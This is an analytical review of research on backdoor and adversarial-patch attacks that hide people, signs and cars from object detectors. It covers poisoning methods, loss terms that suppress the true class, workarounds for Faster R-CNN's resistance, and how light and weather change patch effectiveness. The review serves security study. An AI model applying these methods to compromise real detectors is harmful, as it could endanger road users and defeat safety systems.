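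### Matching the trigger to the person's size

Qian and colleagues argue that earlier backdoors fail in the real world mainly because the attacker pasted in the trigger at one fixed size, while a trigger printed on a shirt looks smaller from farther away. They instead scale the trigger to each person's bounding box. In a digital test on COCO with YOLOv5 and a poisoning rate of 10%, the scaled trigger hid 86% of the people who carried it. Triggers with a fixed width of 20 to 120 pixels hid 31% to 50%, and a version of BadDet hid 20%. The scaled trigger's success rate fell to 78% at a poisoning rate of 2% and to 58% at 1%.

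They then make the backdoor more tolerant of noise with what they call malicious adversarial training. They first compute the change to the trigger's pixels that most disrupts the backdoor, so that the person is detected again. They then train the detector to ignore the person despite that change. Patch designers use random changes for a similar purpose, but they sample typical changes, while this method searches for the most damaging one. Experiments would be needed to show whether real shadows and raindrops resemble these computed changes.

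The physical test used a T-shirt with a face printed on it, filmed with a phone in a corridor and on a rooftop. These are the shares of misses across the three videos in each condition:

| | Indoors | Outdoors, sunny | Outdoors, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean YOLOv5 | 1–5% | 1–4% | 1–3% |
| Baseline backdoor | 7–22% | 3–5% | 4–6% |
| Qian and colleagues' backdoor | 41–69% | 36–63% | 61–78% |

The clean detector rarely missed the wearer, so the backdoor must have caused nearly all the misses in the last row. Rain didn't noticeably weaken the backdoor, but three videos are too few to conclude that rain strengthens it.

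The evidence about light is weaker. None of the videos shows a night scene, and the digital test of "light" changed the images' colour saturation, which is a poor substitute for darkness. A test with rendered people did vary the light sources. The attack succeeded 96% of the time at a medium setting, 88% at the dimmest and 58% at the brightest, apparently with only 24 images per setting. Turning the people away from the camera had a larger effect, reducing success from 100% head-on to 29% at 60 degrees.

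### Penalising the correct class

Dunnett and colleagues doubt that editing the data is enough, arguing that earlier attacks failed in ways the usual metrics don't show. When they repeated BadDet's regional misclassification on COCO, the detectors gave the false label to 99% of the objects with a trigger, but also kept a correctly labelled box on 45% to 76% of them. A car whose detector labels the same sign both "stop sign" and "speed limit" might still stop. Accuracy scores can also mislead. An earlier hiding attack pushed the mAP of Faster R-CNN below 4% on images full of triggers but hid only 44% of the objects.

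Their own method, BadDet+, adds a penalty to the training loss:

P = Σ −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

The sum runs over every predicted box that overlaps enough with an object carrying the trigger. Here z is the detector's raw score for that object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score three units above the threshold adds a penalty of 3.05, a score at the threshold adds 0.69, and a score three units below it adds only 0.05. Training therefore pushes the true class's score down until it is well below the threshold, where the penalty almost disappears. The ordinary loss steers the detector towards whatever the poisoned annotation contains, either the attacker's class or background. For Faster R-CNN, whose class scores compete with each other, the formula uses the true class's score relative to the others.

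The penalty does not depend on where the trigger is. To make a backdoor work at different positions and sizes, the attacker scales the trigger with the object and places it at random within the object's box during training. A convolutional network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, so what it learns about the trigger in one position applies in others. Dunnett and colleagues tested random positions only on traffic signs. On COCO they always put the trigger, a blue square 4 to 24 pixels wide, at the centre of the object.

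The physical evidence comes from an earlier drive-by study's photographs of signs with a real trigger. The table shows the share of these signs missed by detectors trained with randomly placed digital triggers. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a transformer.

| | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+, digital test | 84% | 89% | 92% | 87% |
| BadDet+, photographed signs | 62% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
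| Boxes deleted, no penalty, photographed signs | 15% | 1% | 72% | 20% |

The last row is also a rough control. Faster R-CNN still found 99% of the signs after a failed attack, so neither the blue square nor the quality of the photographs can explain why BadDet+ hid 63%. The penalty made little difference on DINO, however, and it made the misclassification attack on YOLOv5 less effective. On that detector, the original BadDet put the false label on 81% of the photographed signs, against 67% for BadDet+, and left the correct label on fewer of them. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's normal loss already penalizes the true class so heavily that the extra term is excessive.

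BadDet+ isn't always hard to notice either. The hiding version lowered DINO's clean mAP on COCO from 50.4 to 44.4, and a buyer who knew the published figure would probably notice the drop. FCOS and Faster R-CNN lost only about one point.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone can't reliably implant a hiding backdoor, even at very high poisoning rates. This is hard to reconcile with *TransCAB*, where 20 images were enough. The papers also disagree about how background examples affect training. According to *TransCAB*, hiding is easier to teach than misclassification because detectors learn from many background examples, and the unannotated person appears in many of them. Dunnett and colleagues think the many ordinary background examples outweigh the few poisoned ones.

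Differences between the triggers probably explain much of the disagreement. A bright T-shirt covers a large part of the body and only had to hide people, while a tiny square had to hide objects of any class. If so, the conclusion holds for small, general-purpose triggers, and a buyer of outsourced data should still worry about conspicuous ones.

### An object that works from any side

In BadDet+, the trigger has to be on the object that the attacker wants to hide. Liu and colleagues instead want an everyday item to activate the backdoor from anywhere in the scene. They photographed a mug from many angles and pasted one of the views into each poisoned image at a random size and position. They criticise earlier attacks on transformer detectors for using faint patterns at fixed locations, because a camera may not capture a faint pattern and an attacker can't control where in the frame it appears.

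To measure the effect of location on DETR, they moved the trigger across the image in 50-pixel steps and averaged the success rate over all positions. A conventional trigger that was always in the top-left corner during training hid objects of the chosen class in 99.6% of cases when it appeared there, but in only 9.7% on average across all positions. The mug averaged 99.4% at 50 pixels wide and 91.5% at 70 pixels.

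Liu and colleagues tested the attack only digitally, pasting the mug into the test images just as they had pasted it into the training images. The attack varied the mug's angle, size and position, but not the light on it or how much of it was visible. They compared DETOUR only with three attacks from image classification, and not with BadDet+. It is also unclear which dataset they used, because the paper names COCO but its results use labels such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike", which belong to PASCAL VOC. The results show that a detector can learn to respond to an object at many positions and angles, but whether a physical mug would have the same effect remains untested.

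## Do physical backdoor triggers work outside the laboratory?

Two studies that used physical triggers seem to disagree. Ma and colleagues filmed people in the blue T-shirt with the cartoon bear, and one-stage detectors missed the wearer in nearly every frame. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, filmed stickers on road signs and cars, and found that the usual way of planting a backdoor doesn't produce effective attacks in the real world. The results probably differ partly because of how the attackers made their training images, but the studies also used triggers of different sizes and attacks with different aims.

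### The bear T-shirt in 19 videos

Ma and colleagues filmed three volunteers wearing blue, black or yellow shirts with the same bear on them. They cut the videos into still images and drew a box around everyone except the person in blue. This gave them 502 poisoned images, and they added 50 more taken in poor light or from far away. The rest of the training set was about 14,000 ordinary images.

For the test they shot 19 phone videos, about 11,800 frames in all, of wearers who do not appear in the training images. The figures below are the average share of frames in which no box matched the wearer at an IoU of 0.5.

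| Scene (videos) | Light | Distance | People | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (3) | Normal indoor | 1–2 m | 2–3 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor (1) | Indoor, partly backlit | Up to 5 m | 2 | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around the wearer (1) | Normal indoor | About 1 m | 2 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open ground (5) | Sunshine | Up to 7 m | 2–6 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
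| Car park ramp (3) | Dark to bright | Up to 8 m | 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court (3) | Bright sunshine | 1–10 m | Over 10 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Cafeteria (2) | Dim indoor | Under 4 m | Crowd | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The remaining video is a control. These rates are far higher than the 57% that Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt achieved on YOLOv2, though the people, places and detectors were all different.

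Ma and colleagues conclude that distance and lighting matter most and that the attack works well in crowds. The videos can't really support either conclusion, because the conditions changed together. The court had the most people, but also the longest distances and the brightest light. The cafeteria was crowded and dim, and the bystanders didn't know about the experiment, but the wearer was always within 4 metres of the camera and within 10 degrees of facing it. On the court, the basketball players were in the background. A high success rate in a crowd therefore doesn't show that the trigger works when other people partly cover the shirt.

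The evidence on light is mixed too. Ma and colleagues suggest that poorer light made the attack less successful indoors than outdoors, yet it never failed in the dim cafeteria. The viewing angle could explain the two weakest results for YOLOv3, 83% and 89%, since the wearer turned around in both videos. But the weakest result for YOLOv4, 87%, came from the third indoor video, where the wearer faced the camera.

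It is also unclear which frames the success rate includes. Ma and colleagues report that the detector finds the wearer when they turn around and the bear goes out of view, but the attack on CenterNet had a 100% success rate in a video where the wearer turned full circle. Either the rate excludes frames without the bear, or CenterNet sometimes responded to the blue shirt alone.

### How many of the misses did the backdoor cause?

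Ma and colleagues give no miss rate for a clean detector on the same videos, so partial controls are the only way to estimate what share of the misses the backdoor caused. In one video, three people walk down the car park ramp with their backs to the camera, so the blue shirt is visible but the bear isn't. The detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames (0.75%), which suggests that the ramp's poor light and the blue shirt without the bear caused few misses, if any. This control doesn't cover the court or the cafeteria.

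The detector missed the wearers of three blue shirts with other pictures in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. The training images included the bear on other colours but no other pictures on blue, so the detector had more opportunity to learn that the colour matters than that the bear does. Ma and colleagues expect that adding blue shirts with other pictures to the training images would fix this. Without them, the backdoor sometimes also hides people uninvolved in the attack.

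The attack failed on Faster R-CNN, which was trained on the same poisoned images but missed the wearer in only 0.6%, 3.4% and 5.1% of frames in the three court videos. The wearer must therefore have been clearly visible in nearly every frame. YOLOv3 receives a smaller version of each image and may be worse at finding distant people, but the scene alone is unlikely to explain a 100% miss rate.

### Fifty photographs in difficult conditions

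The 50 extra images raised the average success rate on YOLOv3 from 85.88% to 97.88%. The next table shows this change by scene, along with results for Faster R-CNN and for a CenterNet model retrained after the attack. It leaves out the cafeteria and the control.

| Scene | YOLOv3, 502 images | YOLOv3, 552 images | Faster R-CNN, poisoned data only | Faster R-CNN, controlled training | CenterNet after retraining |
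|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 80.8% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Corridor | 79.3% | 98.1% | 1.6% | 98.7% | 67.7% |
| Camera moving around the wearer | 100% | 100% | 3.8% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Open ground | 94.0% | 99.3% | 5.3% | 95.0% | 70.8% |
| Car park ramp | 84.5% | 100% | 58.4% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Basketball court | 76.4% | 100% | 3.0% | 88.5% | 67.1% |
| Average of 16 videos | 85.9% | 97.9% | 14.3% | 94.0% | 78.5% |

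Before the extra images, results varied widely even between videos with the same recorded conditions. The three court videos have the same listed light, angle, distance and number of people, but their success rates were 99%, 72% and 58%. Two of the ramp videos also match on every listed condition, but their rates were 99.7% and 70.4%. On open ground, the attack succeeded in every frame with six people present and in 77% of frames in a similar video with four. An unrecorded factor, perhaps posture or the way the shirt hung, seems to have mattered as much as the listed conditions. The results are much less precise than 11,800 independent frames would give, because each scene has only one to five videos and each second of video contributes 60 nearly identical frames.

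According to *CIS-BA*, the extra images came from scenarios in which the attack had performed poorly. If Ma and colleagues found those weaknesses in the test videos, 97.88% is probably too optimistic for a new location. They also didn't try adding 50 poisoned images from other scenarios, so some of the gain may come simply from having more poisoned images. Still, fixing most of the weaknesses took the attacker very little effort, so a backdoor that fails in the dark may work there if a few dark photographs are added to the training data.

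### Why Faster R-CNN resisted

On Faster R-CNN, the same poisoned data had an average success rate of just 14.26%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the detector's first stage learns. The wearer has no annotation in the poisoned images and so counts as background. One-stage detectors like YOLOv3 learn from nearly all of their candidate boxes, so every poisoned image penalises them for detecting the wearer. The first stage of Faster R-CNN learns from only 256 of the many thousands of anchors in each image, and it picks the background examples at random. Most of these fall elsewhere in the image, so the detector seldom learns to ignore the wearer.

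An attacker who controls the training can get around this in two ways:

1. They annotate the wearer correctly, which lets the training software find the anchors that overlap the wearer by more than 0.7. They then mark these anchors as background, so that the first stage repeatedly sees the wearer as an example of background.
2. They make a copy of each poisoned image with a solid block of colour over the wearer. An extra loss penalises differences between the feature maps of the two images, which trains the network to process the image as if the wearer weren't there.

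The extra loss is

L(f) = average of SmoothL1( F(x), F(x_mask) )

where x is the poisoned image, x_mask the copy with the block, and F the layers that extract features. SmoothL1 is a standard measure of difference that limits the influence of large errors. The attacker adds L(f) to the detector's normal loss whenever a training batch contains poisoned images.

With both changes, the average success rate rose to 94%, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed (79.78, compared with 79.81 for the clean model). The reported experiment combined the two changes, so it doesn't show how much the random sampling mattered. The detector's resistance extends beyond the shirt. Dunnett and colleagues tried to hide photographed road signs from it by deleting annotations, but almost none were hidden.

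The ramp videos are an exception. Even with poisoned data alone, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 89% and 81% of frames in two of the three, but in only 5% in the third. Testing a clean detector on these videos would show whether the backdoor partly worked there or the wearer was hard to see.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a victim downloads a finished detector and trains it further. They fine-tuned the backdoored CenterNet on two new classes, elephant and stop sign, along with clean images of the 20 old ones. The attack's average success rate fell from 98.95% to 78.54%. It stayed at 100% in the four close-range videos but fell to an average of 71% in the twelve that extended beyond 2 metres. The 71% figure is more relevant to a street camera or a car.

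### Stickers on road signs and cars

Doan and colleagues tested backdoors on video filmed from moving vehicles. Their dataset, DriveByFlyBy, has 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, some without a trigger. To film road signs, they mounted a phone on a dashboard and drove past at 30 to 80 km/h, filming from 10 to 60 metres away. The trigger on the signs was a Post-it note or a flower sticker. For cars, they put one of two other stickers on the roof and filmed from a drone about 20 metres up. The videos vary in time of day, but the dataset distinguishes only two light levels, direct sun and shade.

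In some demonstrations, the trigger makes the detector classify stop and give-way signs as 110 km/h speed-limit signs, or cars as motorcycles. In others, the detector misses the sign entirely.

The standard method, which inserts the trigger into training images digitally, works well on image classifiers but did not produce effective attacks on detectors in these real scenes. Doan and colleagues developed a method called MORPHING, which they describe as "remarkably successful". According to Dunnett and colleagues, MORPHING divides a training image into a grid and adds objects carrying the trigger to empty cells. It uses a separate, curated collection that includes images of real triggers, so the detector can train on many examples of the trigger as a camera records it. The method also worked when the annotations were correct, or when the triggers were invisible in the poisoned images.

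To use MORPHING, an attacker needs both the collection of objects and training scenes with enough empty space. Such scenes are easier to find on an open road than on a busy pavement, so the method may be less suitable for poisoning photographs of crowds.

### Photographed and pasted triggers

The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that a physical trigger works when the detector was trained on photographs of it, but not when it was trained on digitally pasted copies. Ma and colleagues trained on photographs of the actual shirt, with real folds, shadows and camera blur. A digital sticker has none of these, and a detector may learn to respond to features that the real sticker lacks, such as unnaturally sharp edges.

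Some evidence supports this, but MORPHING also pastes objects into images, and other pasted triggers have transferred to real objects. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes an attack on lane detection in which digitally altered training images planted a backdoor that real traffic cones could activate. How much the training images vary may matter more than whether the attacker photographed the trigger or pasted it in.

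A fixed trigger size is a particular problem on the road, because a sign looks six times as wide at 10 metres as at 60. Liu and colleagues trained DETR on a pasted trigger 50 pixels wide. The attack succeeded in 87% of cases at that size, but noticeably less often when they enlarged or shrank the trigger, even in the same corner of the image. According to *CIS-BA*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead used an image generator in *Detector Collapse* to create examples of the trigger under varied conditions.

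The most direct test comes from Dunnett and colleagues, who trained four detectors on road-sign images and tested them on photographs from Doan and colleagues' physical sign data. The trigger was a blue square in the training images and a real blue marker on the signs. These are averages over three trigger positions:

| Share of photographed signs | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
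| False label, pasted trigger | 80% | 94% | 80% | 82% |
| False label, MORPHING | 77% | 76% | 42% | 74% |
| Hidden, pasted trigger | 15% | 0.5% | 70% | 36% |
| Hidden, MORPHING | 15% | 8% | 55% | 51% |

For misclassification, pasted triggers worked well on every detector and better than MORPHING. This conflicts with Doan and colleagues' conclusion, at least for a plain blue square, which looks much the same on a screen as on a sign. A flower sticker might transfer less well. Dunnett and colleagues were also testing MORPHING as a rival to their own method. They used different training data and had to adapt MORPHING's hiding attack to cover objects of any class.

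Despite the high rates for false labels, Faster R-CNN still kept the correct label on 99% of the signs with the pasted trigger, and FCOS kept it on 81%, compared with 22% for the other two detectors.

Whether a trigger hides an object depends mostly on the detector. Pasted triggers nearly always failed on Faster R-CNN but usually worked on DINO. Photographing the trigger doesn't solve this problem. Ma and colleagues used photographs, but their shirt also had little effect on Faster R-CNN when they relied on poisoned data alone.

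Trigger size probably explains some of the remaining gap. If both phones had a lens covering 70 degrees, a standard Post-it note in the road video would be about 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and 4 pixels wide at 60 metres. A shirt half a metre wide in Ma and colleagues' videos would be about 70 pixels wide at 10 metres, even though those videos have half the resolution.

How the attacker makes the training images explains some of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in the trigger, the distance, the camera's speed and sometimes the attack's goal. Isolating the effect of photographing the trigger would require training the same detector once on photographs of bear shirts and once on images with the shirts pasted in, then testing both versions on the same videos. Ma and colleagues tested only photographed shirts.

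### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA*, from December 2025, avoids the problem of making training images by using ones that already exist. Its trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which is common enough in ordinary photographs that the attacker only needs to change the annotations. Software searches for pairs of boxes that meet three conditions:

- the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box;
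- the left edge of the person's box lies within the width of the umbrella's box;
- so does the right edge.

In COCO, this search found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 images, or 1.5% of the training set. The attacker then deletes the person's annotation or changes it to "stop sign", and the victim trains the detector normally. The attack became reliable once the poisoned images exceeded about 0.9% of the training set, so it needs an arrangement of objects that appears in at least that share of the images.

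The physical test used nine phone videos and two detectors. Six of the videos varied the conditions. The hiding attack gave these success rates:

| Light | Distance | Angle from facing the camera | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1–11 m | −90° to 90° | 99.8% | 100% |
| Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| Strong sunlight | 3–9 m | −45° to 90° | 100% | 100% |
| Shade and strong sunlight | 4–8 m | 0° | 99.9% | 100% |
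| Indoor | 5.5 m | Full circle | 100% | 96.5% |
| Indoor | 1–17 m | 0° | 98.3% | 96.4% |

None of the tests took place at night, in a crowd or in rain. The longest distance was tested only indoors, with the person facing the camera.

In the other three videos, people moved the umbrella into and out of the trigger position. The hiding attack succeeded in 92% to 99% of the frames that met the conditions. The false-trigger rate is the share of the remaining frames in which the backdoor activated anyway. Averaged over the three videos, it was 0.47% for hiding and 1.13% for misclassification on YOLOv3, and 1.62% and 3.92% on YOLOv8. The highest rate in a single video was 10.99%, for misclassification. Most false triggers occurred when the boxes were close to the edge of the permitted range.

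These frames also provide a partial control. The backdoored detector usually found the same person with the same umbrella when the umbrella was out of position, so its misses depended at least partly on the arrangement, not just on an umbrella being nearby. However, all three videos were shot indoors at 5.5 metres. There is no similar check for backlight, strong sun or 17 metres, and no miss rate for a clean detector.

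*CIS-BA* attributes the high success rates to geometry, which changes less with light and viewpoint than a colour or a printed pattern does. Another plausible explanation is that the training photographs were more varied. COCO shows many different umbrellas and people in many places, while Ma and colleagues had 552 images from their own videos. The detector still has to recognise the person and the umbrella from their pixels, so darkness or heavy occlusion could defeat this trigger as well.

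Distance might eventually weaken the attack too. In YOLOv3, the response to the trigger appeared on the 40 × 40 grid but not on the finer 80 × 80 grid, probably because each cell in the finer grid draws on too small an area to include both objects. Since the finer grid handles small objects, the attack may not work on people who are far away.

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points, so an overall score would hardly reveal the backdoor. But a buyer may already have photographs of the trigger, a person with an umbrella, which would be unlikely if the trigger were a particular T-shirt. If people with umbrellas are as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in its training set, about 75 of those images contain the trigger, and measuring recall on just those images should expose the hiding attack.

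Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026) also use interactions between objects as triggers in *Phantom*. Their attack manipulates non-maximum suppression (NMS) to hide, move or mislabel objects, and they report that it still works in physical environments. Detectors that don't use NMS, such as DETR, would presumably be immune to this mechanism.

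## How do lighting and weather change the effect of a printed pattern?

An attacker computes a patch as a grid of exact colours, but the detector receives a camera image of the printed version. Light, weather and the camera's processing change how both the pattern and its wearer appear in that image. Darkness therefore doesn't necessarily help either the attacker or the detector, and studies that compare light levels have found conflicting results.

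### From pattern to pixels

A simplified model of one colour channel of one pixel is

v = clip( g · ( t · (L · r + h) + n ) )

- v is the recorded value, from 0 to 255.
- L is the light that falls on the print, and r is the share of it that the printed colour reflects.
- h is light that reaches the camera without carrying any of the pattern, such as glare or light scattered by fog.
- t is the exposure time, n is random sensor noise, and g is the gain, which amplifies both signal and noise.
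- clip turns every value above 255 into 255.

Mild dimming leaves a printed pattern largely intact because it darkens all the colours by the same proportion. If two neighbouring colours reflect 80% and 20% of the light and the camera records them as 160 and 40, halving the light gives 80 and 20, and one colour is still four times as bright as the other. In much deeper darkness, the gap between the colours shrinks towards the size of the image noise. An automatic camera compensates with a longer exposure, which blurs anyone who moves, or with more gain, which makes the noise more visible.

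Too much light can erase a printed pattern. If its bright and dark areas have pixel values of 160 and 40, seven times as much light at a fixed exposure would raise them to 1,120 and 280, but the camera records both as 255, its maximum value. Fog that blocks half the reflected light and adds 100 units of its own changes the original values to 180 and 120, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.5. Coloured light is stronger in some colour channels than others, and red ink looks much like black ink under a pure blue lamp.

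A person's outline is coarser than the detail in most patches, so it should survive some of these changes better:

| Cause | Effect on the pattern | Effect on the view of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Shifts the colours | None |
| Glare on a glossy print | Washes out the colours | Little |
| Shadow across the print | Darkens part of it and adds an edge | Little, unless it covers the body |
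| Coloured light | Removes some colour differences | Outline mostly remains |
| Overexposure | Merges the bright colours | Outline remains against a darker background |
| Darkness and sensor noise | Hide small differences | Outline fades too |
| Fog | Lowers contrast | Lowers contrast too |
| Motion blur, strong compression | Remove fine detail | Large shapes last longer |

A camera's image processing seems to affect how well a patch works more than how well the detector finds people without one. Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones, each of which corrects colour, noise and tone differently, for *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024). YOLOv5 detected a person without a patch about equally well on all six devices. But in 20 photographs per device, the patch designed by Thys and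 colleagues hid the person carrying it in 35% of those from a Canon camera and none of those from an iPhone.

An attacker can prepare for these differences by simulating the processing while optimising the patch. Wei and colleagues did this for a new patch, and kept adjusting the simulated settings to weaken it as much as possible. The patch then succeeded in 90% to 100% of photographs on every device. JPEG compression lowered its success rate only from 96% to 93%, and raised that of two simpler versions from about 70% to 90%.

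In Wei and colleagues' digital tests, the older patch hid 20% of people in the original images and 23% to 38% under four simulated camera settings. A patch of random noise also hid more people under those settings, 9% to 15% instead of 7%, so the in-camera processing had probably weakened the detector as well. These results don't fit well with the paper's description of such processing as a natural defence.

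### Overexposure and coloured light

In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh of Graz University of Technology varied these conditions one at a time. They set up a small indoor scene of a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. Next to the objects they placed a patch like Lee and Kolter's, which suppresses detections without covering anything, and ran YOLOv3 on the scene.

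In one experiment, the camera's exposure was fixed and the light was varied from 4 to 61 lux. Dimming the light made little difference to the patch's effect. Once the light was strong enough to clip the image, the patch stopped working, and mAP was the same as without it. When the brightness was changed in software instead, the patch worked over the whole range, so a purely digital test would have missed the failure.

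A level of 61 lux is dimmer than most offices, so the image clipped only because the exposure couldn't adjust. The result applies to overexposure, not to bright light in general. On a road, overexposure is most likely when the light changes faster than the camera adapts, as when a car leaves a tunnel.

Colour had a stronger effect than the software tests suggested. Under a coloured lamp, the patch failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly from blue to magenta. Changing the hue in software disturbed the patch only slightly, and at different hues. Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the software change that best matched the lamp. In one example, the patch lowered mAP to 0.14 in the digital version, but mAP was still 0.40 under the real lamp. An attacker who varies only brightness and contrast during optimisation hasn't prepared the pattern for coloured street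 lighting or shop signs.

In two further digital tests, heavy blur removed the patch's effect, but reducing the number of colours in the image did not, apparently because the patch kept many of its own colours.

The printed patch also tolerated tilts of up to 40 degrees in either direction. It stopped working when it was rotated more than about 20 degrees around the third axis, which seems to be the camera's line of sight. Both limits exceed the 5 degrees of tilt and 10 degrees of rotation that Lee and Kolter sampled in their original design. All these results come from one indoor scene without a real person in it.

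### Three light levels in AttackScenes

An older comparison, *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), uses virtual people. Huang, Gao and colleagues built AttackScenes, a set of 20 rendered indoor and outdoor scenes with 18 camera positions and three light levels. They put patterns on three, seven or eight regions of a figure's clothes and accessories. They tested two versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, one that extracts features with VGG-16 and one that uses ResNet-101.

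The table shows the share of images in which the detector still labelled the person correctly, with 360 images at each light level. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| | Dark | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standing, no pattern | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| VGG-16, standing, three regions | 64% | 36% | 18% |
| VGG-16, sitting, eight regions | 60% | 47% | 32% |
| ResNet-101, standing, no pattern | 99% | 99% | 100% |
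| ResNet-101, standing, three regions | 73% | 69% | 70% |
| ResNet-101, sitting, eight regions | 49% | 57% | 62% |

Huang, Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack is generally weaker in the dark, because the camera records the pattern poorly. The results for VGG-16 support this, as the three-region pattern caused a loss of 33 points in the dark and 82 in bright light. With the same kind of pattern, ResNet-101 lost similar amounts, 26 points in the dark and 30 in bright light. For a seated person, the loss was larger in the dark (51 points) than in bright light (37 points).

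Both detectors found at least 93% of people without a pattern even at the darkest level. Because darkness alone caused few misses, the pattern's effect is unusually easy to isolate. However, AttackScenes does not cover darkness severe enough to cause many misses by itself.

In a physical test, volunteers walked towards a camera, and the detector labelled them correctly in 15% to 34% of frames, depending on the scene. The attack was reportedly much more effective in brighter scenes, but the paper doesn't match these figures to light levels, so the size of lighting's effect is unknown. Motion blur weakened the attack.

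### Sun, shade and artificial weather from above

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared printed patches in sun and shade. They laid patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and filmed the cars from 40 metres up in a building. For each car, they divided YOLOv3's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without one. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch removed three quarters of the score.

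For a parked grey car, the ratio was 0.25 in the sun and 0.26 in the shade. For a white car, it was 0.29 in the sun and 0.20 in the shade, so the attack was slightly stronger in the shade. With only two cars, this difference could easily have another cause. We also can't tell from the ratios whether the score without a patch fell in the shade.

Drone footage of a car park gave much larger differences, from 0.21 for a blue car in the shade to 0.75 for a white car in the sun. But each car appeared in only one kind of light, and the blue car had a lower score even without a patch, so the effect of the light can't be separated from the effect of the car.

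Du and colleagues also pasted patches into photographs and used software to add rain, snow, fog, autumn colours and changes in sunlight. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* repeated this digital test in 2026 and added mAP. (Its outdoor figures reproduce those from 2021, so they aren't a second trial.)

| mAP on the street photographs | Original images | With artificial weather |
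|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56.2 | 34.2 |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| Optimised pattern on the roof | 6.0 | 7.1 |

Artificial weather alone lowered the detector's score by 22 points. An optimised patch on the roof lowered it by 50 points in the original images and 27 in bad weather. In the paper's control, a random pattern accounted for 36 of the 50 points and 18 of the 27, so optimisation added 14 and 9 points. These results for roof patches contradict the paper's claim that such losses come mainly from the optimised pattern.

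Including weather in the optimisation didn't clearly help the attacker. In the original images, a roof patch optimised with weather effects lowered objectness by 54%, and one optimised without them lowered it by 73%. In bad weather, the reductions were 54% and 64%. Du and colleagues had found the same pattern and called it curious. Compromising between conditions may have weakened the patch, as it did Lee and Kolter's. However, the patch optimised with weather effects lowered mAP slightly further, to 4.1 in the original images and 6.4 in bad weather, so whether including weather helps depends on the measure.

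### Roadside cameras in five kinds of weather

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) contains the most detailed comparison for pedestrians. It presents clothing designed to hide people from roadside cameras that look down on them. The software renders a moving figure under randomly placed lights, covers its clothes with a repeating texture, and runs the seams between tiles through areas the detector is insensitive to. To encourage long unbroken disappearances, an extra loss penalises a reappearance more heavily the longer the person has been hidden.

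The weather test used the simulator of Lian and colleagues, which can change the weather while the person, the camera and the background stay the same. The virtual camera pointed down at 60 degrees from 8 to 12 metres away and captured the person from eight sides. Each pattern appeared in 3,600 images, or 720 per weather setting if the images were divided equally.

Each of the five patterns tested was optimised against a different detector. Only one clean baseline is reported, which suggests that all five were evaluated on the same detector, probably YOLOv5. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of detections that failed, including those that would have failed without the pattern. The table gives the average over the five patterns, with the range in brackets.

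| | Sunny day | Clear night | Hard rain | Fog | Fog and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed detections, clean | 5.6% | 30.6% | 6.9% | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| ASR with pattern | 36.8% (29–46) | 70.2% (54–79) | 32.5% (21–43) | 67.5% (56–79) | 65.2% (57–79) |
| **Failures added by the pattern** | 31 points | 40 points | 26 points | 41 points | 51 points |
| AP, clean | 71.4 | 48.4 | 69.2 | 53.0 | 60.5 |
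| AP with pattern | 49.1 (46–51) | 32.8 (28–40) | 56.5 (50–65) | 30.9 (25–39) | 30.1 (24–37) |
| **AP lost to the pattern** | 22 points | 16 points | 13 points | 22 points | 30 points |

*AdvSerial* reports its highest ASR, 79.17%, in clear night and in fog with rain, though the same figure also appears under plain fog. At night, the pattern made for YOLOv2 reached that figure, but the detector already failed on 30.56% of the clean images, so the pattern added 49 points. In fog with rain, the pattern made for Deformable DETR added much more, 65 points, because the baseline was only 13.89%.

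Measured by AP, the pattern did less damage at night than in sunshine, even though it caused more failed detections at night. AP fell by an average of 39 points between a sunny day without the pattern and a night with it. Darkness alone accounts for 23 of these points and the pattern for 16.

The two measures may conflict because darkness brings the detector's confidence scores for people closer to the threshold, so a small drop caused by the pattern hides more of them, while AP doesn't depend on a single threshold. Fog with rain is the only setting in which both measures show a clearly stronger attack than in sunshine. In hard rain, both show a weaker one.

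The labels for the simulated weather don't form a scale of severity. Hard rain barely affected the clean detector, and fog with rain was easier for it than fog alone. The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Of the 30 failure rates, 26 are exact multiples of 1/72, which would fit 72 distinct views, such as eight angles at nine distances. With 72 independent cases, a measured rate of 79% would be compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 87%.

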